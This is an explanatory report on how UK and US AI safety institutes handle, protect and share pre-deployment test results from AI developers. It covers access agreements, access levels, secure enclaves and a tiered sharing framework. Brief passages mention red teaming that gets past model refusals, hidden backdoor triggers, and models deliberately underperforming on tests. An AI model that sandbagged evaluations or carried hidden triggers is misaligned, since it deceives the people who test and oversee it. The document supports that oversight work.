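# How AI safety institutes decide whether to share companies' pre-deployment test results

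## What AI safety institutes do and why they depend on companies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States each set one up in 2023, and several other governments followed. Institutes run many of their tests before a model is released, with the developer's permission, so they often learn things about the model that few people outside the company know. Other governments, other institutes and the public would like this information too, but the company usually prefers to keep it private, at least before launch, and can stop cooperating if an institute shares too much. Institutes therefore have to decide who gets each result, in how much detail and when.

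### The UK and US institutes

The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is part of central government and has more than 100 technical staff. AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it lists "sharing findings with allies" as part of that work. It would therefore be failing at part of its job if it shared its results only with the developers.

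The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. By late October 2026 it had become CAISSI, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described that renaming as recent. The extra S comes from "super intelligence", which the federal government has adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).

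NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the institute's current name, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. The institute signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which presumably makes it warier of sharing an American model's bad test results with foreign officials.

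### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's abilities or safeguards before its release. Safeguards are measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, that stop users from getting dangerous help from it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the areas the institute concentrated on in its first year or so: help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, effects on people and society, the ability to act for long periods without supervision, and the strength of safeguards.

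The least laborious method is a set of questions whose answers are graded by a second AI model, using a rubric written by specialists. The institute calibrates this grader against marks from human experts. To test hacking skills, evaluators give the model software tools and a target computer system, and the model scores if it finds a "flag" hidden in the system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. They may follow a planned scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or start from a loose goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The most laborious method is the uplift study, which measures whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search.

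Time is short before a launch, so the institute arranged these methods in tiers. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. If something worrying turns up, the institute moves to standard testing, which takes another one to two weeks and includes hand-crafted attempts to draw out the model's abilities. Elevated testing, with full red teaming and sometimes an uplift study, can take several weeks. The institute described this scheme as a pilot and left open how often light testing misses something that longer testing would catch.

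### What comes out of a test

The simplest result an institute can produce is a score. Scale AI, an American company, built a chemistry test called DualChem in partnership with the US institute and put its 600 questions to about 30 leading models. FedScoop reported that the models were generally about 50% accurate and that the best reached roughly 67%. Such scores don't directly measure how dangerous a model is. The AI Security Institute compares its scores with those of human experts and novices and of other leading models, and it warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Even a score by itself can be sensitive while a model is unreleased. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper on sharing between institutes, Thurnherr (2025) points out that leaked results could steer competitors or malicious actors towards lines of research they would otherwise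 have passed over.

The scores are based on transcripts, the full record of what testers typed and how the model replied. An outsider needs the transcripts to check a score properly, but they may also contain the instructions that the test was designed to look for.

Safeguard testing produces a list of specific prompts or tricks that got past the model's refusals. The developer can use the list to fix the model, but others could use it to attack the model, at least until the fix is in place.

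The UK institute publishes some of its testing methods, including Inspect, its open-source software for running tests. But an institute has its own reason to withhold its test questions, even from the model's developer. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning roughly that they do well on familiar questions without having the ability the questions are supposed to measure. Techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities are even riskier to share because, as Thurnherr notes, a leak could help people misuse existing models.

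Finally, the institute reaches an overall judgement on how much the model adds to a risk and how well the safeguards hold. This judgement does not certify that the model is safe. The AI Security Institute considered the science "too nascent" for anyone to give confident assurance of a system's safety. A judgement is easy to share because it need not contain secret details, but without them the recipient has to trust the institute.

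### Why the institutes need the developers

An institute can do much of this work alone if the model is already available to download. For example, the US institute published an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Most of the leading American models run on computers that the developer controls, so before release an outsider can reach them only through the developer.

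Companies also keep the useful details secret. Testers learn more about a model's limits if they can give it extra training on the subject of the test or know how its safeguards work, and both require the company's help. Thurnherr adds that an institute may not know what specific information to request. A company that has lost trust in an institute could therefore answer every question and still leave out important information.

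The UK institute has no legal power to demand the model or the details. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would require legislation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps in British AI policy. The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

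Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records an exchange on this point in the House of Lords in June 2026. A peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their public launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. The institute could only advise Anthropic, which made the decision to release them. The episode does not prove that the release was reckless, because a developer can repair a weakness or judge it minor.

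Several groups want to change this. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in July 2026 for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament the same month that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. The government had not announced any mandatory testing. Thurnherr expects companies' goodwill to matter less to an institute if access can be compelled, which would also make sharing results less risky for the institute.

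A British law would have limited reach, however, because companies overseas build and host most of the leading models. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes British access as dependent on commercial relationships that others can alter or withdraw. Foreign governments can also disrupt access, as when a White House request to the companies interrupted the UK institute's early access for 17 days in autumn 2026. The US institute is closer to the developers, many of which are American, but its agreements with them are also voluntary.

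Companies also depend on the institutes to some degree. The AI Security Institute argues that developers gain an independent check on their safety claims and a fuller picture of their own models, and that government testers can contribute national security knowledge. A company that values these benefits has some reason to tolerate some sharing of its test results, though it is hard to say in advance how much.

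### Who could use a result

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by the French national institute for evaluators with limited resources. The French institute advises them to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what finding would change the next step. The same questions help decide where a result should go.

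The developer can respond to a test finding most effectively and quickly, by strengthening safeguards or postponing the launch. Telling the developer also reveals no company secrets, since the model is the developer's own. But the developer has a financial interest in the release and may interpret an ambiguous finding in its own favor.

An institute's own government can prepare defences, brief its security agencies or change the law, and ministers do not always need test data to do so. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026, and he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The passages Burnham read out name no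 model or company, so he could use the institute's judgement in public without exposing anyone's secrets.

An allied institute can repeat a test or contribute skills that the first institute lacks. The UK and US institutes have a memorandum of understanding, and NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test among their shared work. If the ally already has its own access to the model, sharing results with it reveals relatively little new information.

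The international network is a much larger audience. It began in November 2024 as a forum for institutes to exchange research, methods and test results. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. According to Thurnherr, members agreed to share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what is appropriate. The network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title in December 2025 and the UK took over as coordinator, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reported. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The AI Security Institute lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

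Members with little direct access to developers could use test results to judge which risks are coming and build up their own testing. Thurnherr sees benefits for companies too, because institutes that agree on methods and standards will make fewer conflicting demands of them. The network's recent output has mostly been about methods. At its meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it marked the completion of its first best-practice guidance, which covers topics such as how to choose benchmarks and make results comparable.

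Publication would let customers, researchers and journalists compare a company's safety claims with independent findings, but it would also expose those findings to rivals and attackers. The Canadian institute proposes being open about an evaluation's purpose and methodology while practising "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as weapons-related datasets and insights into breaking safeguards. British ministers have been less open. When an MP asked in January 2026 which companies had given the UK institute their newest models before release, Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

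Suppose that two weeks before a launch, an institute's testers find that a model can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory step that earlier models got wrong. The evidence is a set of automated scores and a few days of expert probing, and a full study could run past the launch date. The institute has to tell the developer, because only the developer can fix the model or hold it back. Ministers may want to alert the health and security agencies. An ally could check the finding if the developer has agreed to let the ally see it. Telling the network would warn its nine other members but also reveal an unreleased product's abilities to them, and a public warning would reach people who might try to use the ability. If the ability is real, telling too few people may leave those harmed with no time to prepare, but telling too many may lead the developer to give the institute less access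 to its next model.

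## Agreements on what an institute may see and pass on

Whether the testers in that example could warn an ally or a health agency would depend partly on what the institute had promised the developer before testing began. Those promises belong in an access agreement, the written terms on which a developer lets an institute test a model and see related information. It is easier to settle early who may see a bad result, because two weeks before a launch the developer has a lot of money at stake. The British and American governments have published some of their terms with developers, but these contain very little about passing results on.

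### What an agreement has to settle

An agreement has to identify the models it covers. A phrase like "major new models" leaves room for argument over whether it includes an updated version of an old model, or a model the company uses only internally. The institute also needs to know that it is testing the version customers will get. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on privacy in outside testing, that a developer could otherwise submit one version for testing and launch another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary ID that reveals nothing about its design. The institute would still have to trust the developer to apply the IDs honestly, at least until cryptography can verify them.

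Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, testers can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But a longer period takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the launch. The model may also change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to it.

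The two sides must also agree on how much access the institute gets. Testers might only send the model prompts and read its replies, or they might also examine the model's internals and read the company's own test reports. More access improves the testing, but the results contain more of the company's secrets and are harder to share.

The most important term for sharing is who may see the results. "The institute" could mean the people who ran the test, their whole department, or anyone in government with a security clearance and a reason to ask. An agreement could name the permitted readers, require the developer's consent each time, or allow sharing by default with some exceptions. Requiring consent lets the developer block sharing when it has the strongest motive to do so. Sharing by default avoids this, but a nervous developer may then give the institute less information.

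A developer may reasonably want to read a draft report before publication to check it for design secrets or for weaknesses it has not yet fixed. But if the developer can also block the report, it can suppress results just because they are embarrassing. Letting the developer remove only certain kinds of information, within a fixed number of days, would protect the secrets and leave the institute in charge of its conclusions.

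After a test, the institute may still hold transcripts, company documents and working passwords. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of outside testing, along with model theft and accidental exposure. Time limits on access are one of the principles behind its proposed controls. Deleting old transcripts limits the damage from a leak, but makes it harder for the institute to compare the next model with this one or to defend a finding the company disputes.

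The institute and the developer also need to settle what happens after a breach. The agreement could specify how quickly the institute must tell the developer, who investigates, and whether access stops for one official, one model or the whole institute. Without such terms, the developer's obvious response is to withhold its next model, and the institute could lose as much access over a careless email as over a serious leak.

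### The US agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what the two sides intend to do. The memoranda provide for access to major new models before and after public release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The announcement summarises the memoranda but does not reproduce them.

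The U.S. institute also planned to work closely with the UK institute to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The two institutes were partners under a memorandum on information-sharing and staff exchanges, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The companies therefore had public notice that a foreign government's testers would take part. NIST did not say whether those testers could see complete results or whether the companies could object.

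Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break this figure down by company or by whether the tests took place before or after release. Even naming an unreleased model may reveal to competitors that it exists.

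NIST says developers often give the institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model could do if a user got past its refusals. Results from such a version can look more alarming than results from the version customers will get, so anyone who receives them needs to know which version the institute tested.

Evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies. A developer that signs with the institute therefore accepts that people elsewhere in government may see its results. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where testers can use secret material in their questions. But if officials classify the findings too, the institute may be unable to show them to foreign partners, outside researchers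 or even most of the developer's own staff.

NIST added that these agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* identifies the renegotiated deals as the 2024 ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) instead describes the three new agreements as renegotiated, but MeriTalk's reading fits NIST's wording better. NIST did not say which terms had changed. The announcement does not mention the UK institute, but this is weak evidence that it no longer gives feedback.

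The stated purpose of the agreements has also widened. In 2024 NIST wrote mainly about safety research, but by 2026 it also wanted the government to understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition in AI. That gives officials who work on trade or defence a reason to ask for results that a developer may have thought of as safety information.

The audience for test results may have grown again since then. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the institute were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the institute's independence. The request does not show that anyone passed on a company's test results. But a developer that agreed to testing by a technical agency might regard informal briefings to the White House as oversharing, even though the information would stay within the government.

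Microsoft announced agreements with the US and UK institutes on the same day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work to test its models, assess safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that the company and the US institute will develop shared datasets and workflows for the tests. Two institutes with their own agreements can each question the developer directly, so they depend less on each other for information. However, a company that helps build the test data will know some of the test questions in advance.

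The public terms of the institute's agreements set no minimum testing period. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that provides for voluntary government vetting for up to 30 days before release, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The administration agreed on a testing framework with companies that August but did not publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

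A developer can turn down an agreement, at least for a while. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Meta in June 2026 as the only major American developer that had still not signed one. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting their latest models and that the White House was urging Meta to do the same. Agreements are voluntary, but companies can still face government pressure. That month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien reported that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default. A company negotiating with the US institute knows that other parts of the same government can disrupt its launches.

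### The UK memoranda

The British government has published the full text of three memoranda with developers, but they mostly cover subjects such as AI in public services and scientific research. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which contains the UK institute, signed all three. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their research, through the institute, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The text contains no terms for testing a model.

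DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) goes a little further by stating that the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and an effort to deepen knowledge of model capabilities and risks across government. Such a programme could give other departments what OpenAI tells the institute, but neither side committed to setting one up.

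Google DeepMind made the most specific promise. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give the institute "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. It will also exchange technical information about the models' capabilities and effects, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum runs for 36 months. It does not define "priority", set a minimum testing period or commit the company to giving access before release. Its data clause requires the parties to comply with privacy law and to make a separate agreement before they process personal data. The clause has little bearing on capability tests, where the sensitive material is more likely to be a transcript or a description of a safeguard than personal data.

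The institute and Google DeepMind announced a separate research memorandum on the same day in December 2025. Writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) say that it will share access to proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two sides will publish joint reports. The company has a say over the text of a joint report because the report is published under its name too. Isaac and Larter also say that the company and the institute have worked together on testing since November 2023, and AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents the new memorandum as building on that work. The testing therefore predates both memoranda by two years and presumably has its own terms.

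All three published memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. A company could not enforce its memorandum in court if the institute passed on something the company wanted kept secret, nor could the institute if the company gave it access late. But each memorandum leaves other binding agreements unaffected, so a confidential contract, such as a non-disclosure agreement, could still restrict what the institute does with its results.

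The table below compares what is public in each country. "Not disclosed" means that the term appears in neither the official announcements nor the published memoranda, though it may appear in a confidential document.

| Term | US agreements | UK memoranda |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI; frontier models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Google DeepMind's frontier models; not disclosed for Anthropic and OpenAI |
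| How early | Before and after release; number of days not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| How deep | Often models with reduced or removed safeguards; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Who may see results | Evaluators from across government may take part; full list not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Developer's review of publications | Not disclosed | Joint reports planned with Google DeepMind; right of review not disclosed |
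| How long the institute keeps data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What happens after a breach | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The undisclosed terms are mostly the ones that govern sharing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an institute that says nothing about a model chose to or had agreed to, or whether one that shares something has complied with its agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how an institute stores company files could help someone steal them. Secrecy is harder to justify for a term such as whether a developer can block a report, because disclosing it would reveal nothing about any model.

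### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose a common vocabulary for how much a developer shows its testers. Their three access levels, AL1 to AL3, combine access to the model, information about it and the time allowed. They intend the levels to match three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

At AL1, testers have "black-box" access: they can send prompts to the model and read its output but cannot look inside. Unlike ordinary customers, they also get versions saved at different points in training, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the model's written reasoning, and they can switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. The developer tells them which sensitive topics the training data included, what standing instructions the model has, and how its filters work and perform, but makes only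 brief statements about its own test results. Testing lasts at least 20 business days. Testers therefore learn a good deal about the model's abilities and safeguards but little about how the company built it. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 suits a minor update or a model that poses little risk.

AL2 adds "grey-box" access, a limited view of the model's workings. Testers can train the model further on their own data, which may bring out abilities that prompting misses. They can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. These make scores more precise, because testers can read off how likely a correct answer is without asking the same question many times. But someone with enough of these probabilities can work out details of the design, including the model's size. The developer also explains its own testing methods and how it set up the model's tools. AL2 suits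 a model considerably more capable than the last one. The minimum period is still 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside testers longer.

AL3 allows "white-box" access, which means testers can examine and alter the model's internal calculations. This may expose behaviour that no prompt would reveal, including deliberate underperformance on tests. Testers also receive a detailed breakdown of the training data, the company's full internal test reports and transcripts, and the exact thresholds at which its filters act. Testing lasts more than 20 business days. AL3 carries the greatest risk because testers could use what they see to reconstruct parts of the model or, in the extreme, to copy it. Charnock and colleagues would reserve AL3 for dramatic advances in capability where the release decision depends on the results, or for cases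 where technical protections make it safe. They wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Real arrangements do not match a single level. The UK institute had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5, well short of the AL1 minimum. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI have given the UK and US institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' design details, known weaknesses and scores, which is closer to AL2. Charnock and colleagues accept such mixtures and suggest that one kind of access can partly make up for another. For instance, a developer in a hurry could provide next-word probabilities so that testers need fewer runs. This has limits, because black-box testers may miss a hidden trigger planted in a model even if they have all the training data.

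Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies, because existing legal and technical safeguards can handle the risks. They based the levels on public information, but companies may give institutes more access than they announce. The levels cover only what the tester receives, so an institute would need a separate rule for what it can pass on. That rule could reasonably be stricter for findings that rest on AL3 access than for a score from black-box testing.

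### Ways to reveal less

Technical limits on access can serve some of the same purpose as a confidentiality clause, because an institute cannot leak what it never received. Charnock and colleagues describe one option, in which testers run certain grey-box and white-box tests through an online interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can also give testers temporary accounts that expire automatically, restrict each person to the files needed for the job, and log who opened which files. It can keep its most sensitive documents in a reading room on its own premises.

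A developer can also answer a question without handing over the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, once asked OpenAI whether OpenAI's internal results contradicted METR's findings, and OpenAI attested that they did not. A yes-or-no answer reveals almost none of the underlying data, but the tester has to trust the company's answer.

Hurel and colleagues match the risks of outside testing with technical, procedural and contractual controls, and assign each control to the developer, the tester or both. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They considered private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators. Their controls may be useful to institutes, but they did not examine what happens when an official's colleagues in other departments want to see the results.

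OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has built a system that lets researchers ask questions about data they never see. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe a 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion. The company put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to practise on. The researchers wrote code to check whether the platform disproportionately promoted sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion approved the code, and the system ran it on the real data and found that the platform did not. This arrangement protects the company well, but it lets the company refuse any question it dislikes.

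### The secure-enclave trial

OpenMined later ran a trial with the UK institute and Anthropic using a secure enclave, which is protected computing hardware that lets two parties run a test together without either seeing the other's secret material. Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied biology questions and answers and the code for putting the questions to the model. Both parties had to approve the code. OpenMined then loaded the model and the questions into the enclave, which ran the approved code and issued certificates proving that it had run nothing else. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Once everything was set up, the test took less than two hours.

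According to Beers and Toner, the trial proved that a government body and an AI company can negotiate joint control of an evaluation and enforce it. That is useful, since each party got the information it needed and could veto any step of the computation. But the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the biology questions came from a public dataset, so neither party had anything to hide and nobody had a reason to try to break in. The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether a company would trust an enclave with its most valuable unreleased model, or whether a security agency would trust one with its questions about weapons.

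GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so a two-hour run is weak evidence of how long a test of a leading model would take. Beers and Toner expect scaling up to need significant engineering work, although they believe the basic research problems have been solved. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

Bucknall and colleagues also note that the trial covered only benchmarking, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. Expert red teaming would be harder to fit into this arrangement, because a specialist decides what to try next after reading the model's last reply. They add that the institute had to learn the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together. This did not matter for GPT-2, whose design is public, but architecture is one of the things developers most want to hide in a new model.

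Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security or intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. That may be fair for questions about a recommendation system, where OpenMined's software has already worked on private data, but a single trial on public material is too little to support it for leading AI models. Even with a perfect enclave, the score has to be readable when it comes out, and the institute and the developer must still agree on who may read it.

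### What evaluators need to keep from developers

The enclave hid Anthropic's model from the institute and the institute's questions from Anthropic. Bucknall and colleagues argue that protecting the evaluator's information is essential to reliable testing and that current arrangements rarely do it. They define the problem using sets of information, where *P*<sub>M</sub> is what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator needs from the owner. A privacy problem exists if the two sets overlap (*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The design of a safety filter, for example, could easily belong to both. Similarly, *P*<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs from the evaluator. If these also overlap, the problem is mutual, and neither side can get everything it needs unless the other gives up something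 it wants to protect.

Evaluators want to keep their questions secret to prevent overfitting and to stop dangerous material from leaking. The scoring method can also be worth hiding, because a developer that knows it can improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software recognised official tests from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls worked outside them. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

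Outside testers usually reach a model through an interface on the developer's computers, so the developer could record every question. Some developers promise certain customers not to retain their data, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether this promise covers outside evaluations or whether a tester could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, considered the risk of recording serious enough that they tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. An institute could ask for a contract that bars the developer from keeping its questions or training on them, but the public terms of the British and American agreements include no such ban.

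Developers have a fair reason to watch, however. Testers may be using a model without safeguards, and the company needs to know that they are staying within agreed limits and protecting its secrets. The records that would show this also reveal the testers' questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. This would not require new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the same third party. Developers might one day be able to use cryptography to prove that they are not recording the questions, though Bucknall and colleagues knew of no existing work on this.

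Bucknall and colleagues also consider two objections to secrecy for evaluators. The first is that outsiders can judge the quality of a test only if they can see how it works. Bucknall and colleagues find this compelling, and propose more openness in less sensitive areas and perhaps a body that accredits evaluators. The second is that developers know their own models best and can help testers do better work. Anthropic said that when it read the final report of an early audit by ARC, the group that became METR, it realised it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that deeper access would give evaluators many of the same benefits, even if they had to rediscover some things the developer already knew. But the developer may refuse deeper access in order to protect its own secrets.

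While testing remains voluntary, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's privacy terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could favor evaluators too much and leave companies' models less secure.

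## Sorting results by sensitivity and weighing whether to share them

An institute often lacks clear instructions, from an agreement or from its own government, for deciding who may see a result. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to share evaluation outcomes with other countries that would use the models, provided that officials could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", but did not explain how officials should judge this.

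Thurnherr has proposed the most detailed method so far for deciding what the UK and US institutes should share with the international network. Thurnherr lists three benefits of sharing and two main risks, then uses two questions to sort information into three tiers.

### What an institute gains by sharing

Sharing can build consensus about which risks are real and how to test for them. That consensus spares companies conflicting demands and leaves developers with less to gain by moving to a country with weak standards. Thurnherr suggests that the institutes support their proposed standards with evidence. For instance, a government that has seen a model fail a test has more reason to require that test.

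Another benefit of sharing is trust between institutes. Other governments may expect the UK and US institutes to use their closer access to companies to protect everyone. If the two institutes keep what they learn to themselves and something goes wrong, they could face a backlash. Thurnherr expects openness now to make other members more willing to cooperate later, when the stakes may be higher.

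Sharing also builds capacity, which is limited even in Britain and the United States. If the two institutes pass on tools, methods and early findings, others can avoid repeating work and start contributing their own research. Early notice also gives them time to prepare. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) argues that if companies give warning before they train a powerful model, evaluators can get their tests ready and governments are less likely to overreact in a hurry. Sharing test results early should have the same benefits.

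An institute can get many of these benefits without revealing anything about a particular model. It can share standards, software and advice on running an institute, which contain few company secrets and probably do the most to build capacity. Sharing specific results matters more for trust, because partners may reasonably doubt an institute that shares its methods but never its findings.

### What it risks

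A developer that loses trust in an institute may hold back information, and Thurnherr expects it to become harder to work with on standards too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also says that information sharing depends heavily on trust and warns that its value erodes quickly when participants fear exposure. Companies have an obvious interest in making this argument, and it doesn't show how often they actually withdraw cooperation.

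Leaks are the other main risk, and every extra recipient makes one more likely. Leaked information could help a competing state's companies catch up, or help criminals or terrorists misuse AI. Thurnherr adds that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to follow safety precautions, so they might also cause accidents. Sharing only safety research would not avoid the problem, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more reliable, and therefore more useful to everyone, including attackers.

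*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes further risks. A precise measure of a dangerous ability lets anyone trying to build that ability track their progress. Joint testing may give a partner privileged access to the model or the test systems, which a hostile partner could tamper with. A test of hacking skills may require a country to reveal sensitive knowledge, even if the developer agrees to let the institute share the results. The network's members are mostly allies, so they have less reason to fear tampering than rival states do, but they could still lose documents that are shared with them.

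Thurnherr lists three smaller problems but leaves them out of the framework. Preparing information for others takes staff time and money. An institute that has announced a strategy to several partners may find it hard to change course. Institutes that rely too much on each other's work may all make the same mistake. This last problem is serious for test results, because if one institute runs a faulty test and nine others accept the score without checking it, nobody may notice the fault.

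### The two questions

Thurnherr assumes that an item would be useful to share and then asks two questions about it:

1. Does it include potentially sensitive or proprietary information?
2. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks?

An official can answer each question "no", "unclear" or "yes". If both answers are no, the institute shares the item with the network. If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, it decides case by case, according to domestic priorities. If either answer is yes, it does not share the item with the network for now, although it might share it with a single trusted ally.

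If the answer to either question is yes, the official therefore withholds the item, however useful it would be. This makes the method quick and cautious, which suits an official who has a few days to decide and cannot take a document back after sending it. But the method makes no allowance for an emergency in which the network needs the information despite the risk.

The instruction to follow domestic priorities is also vague. A trade official might want to protect a national company's lead, while a health official might want to warn other countries about a biological risk, and both could fairly call their aim a domestic priority. An institute would need to decide in advance whose view prevails.

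### The three tiers

The answers produce three tiers, which Thurnherr calls "No Brainers", the "Gray Area" and "High Trust" information.

| Tier | What the institute does | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| No Brainers | Shares with the network by default | Lessons on running an institute; research agendas; standards for evaluations and risk management; evaluation software; definitions of an AI incident |
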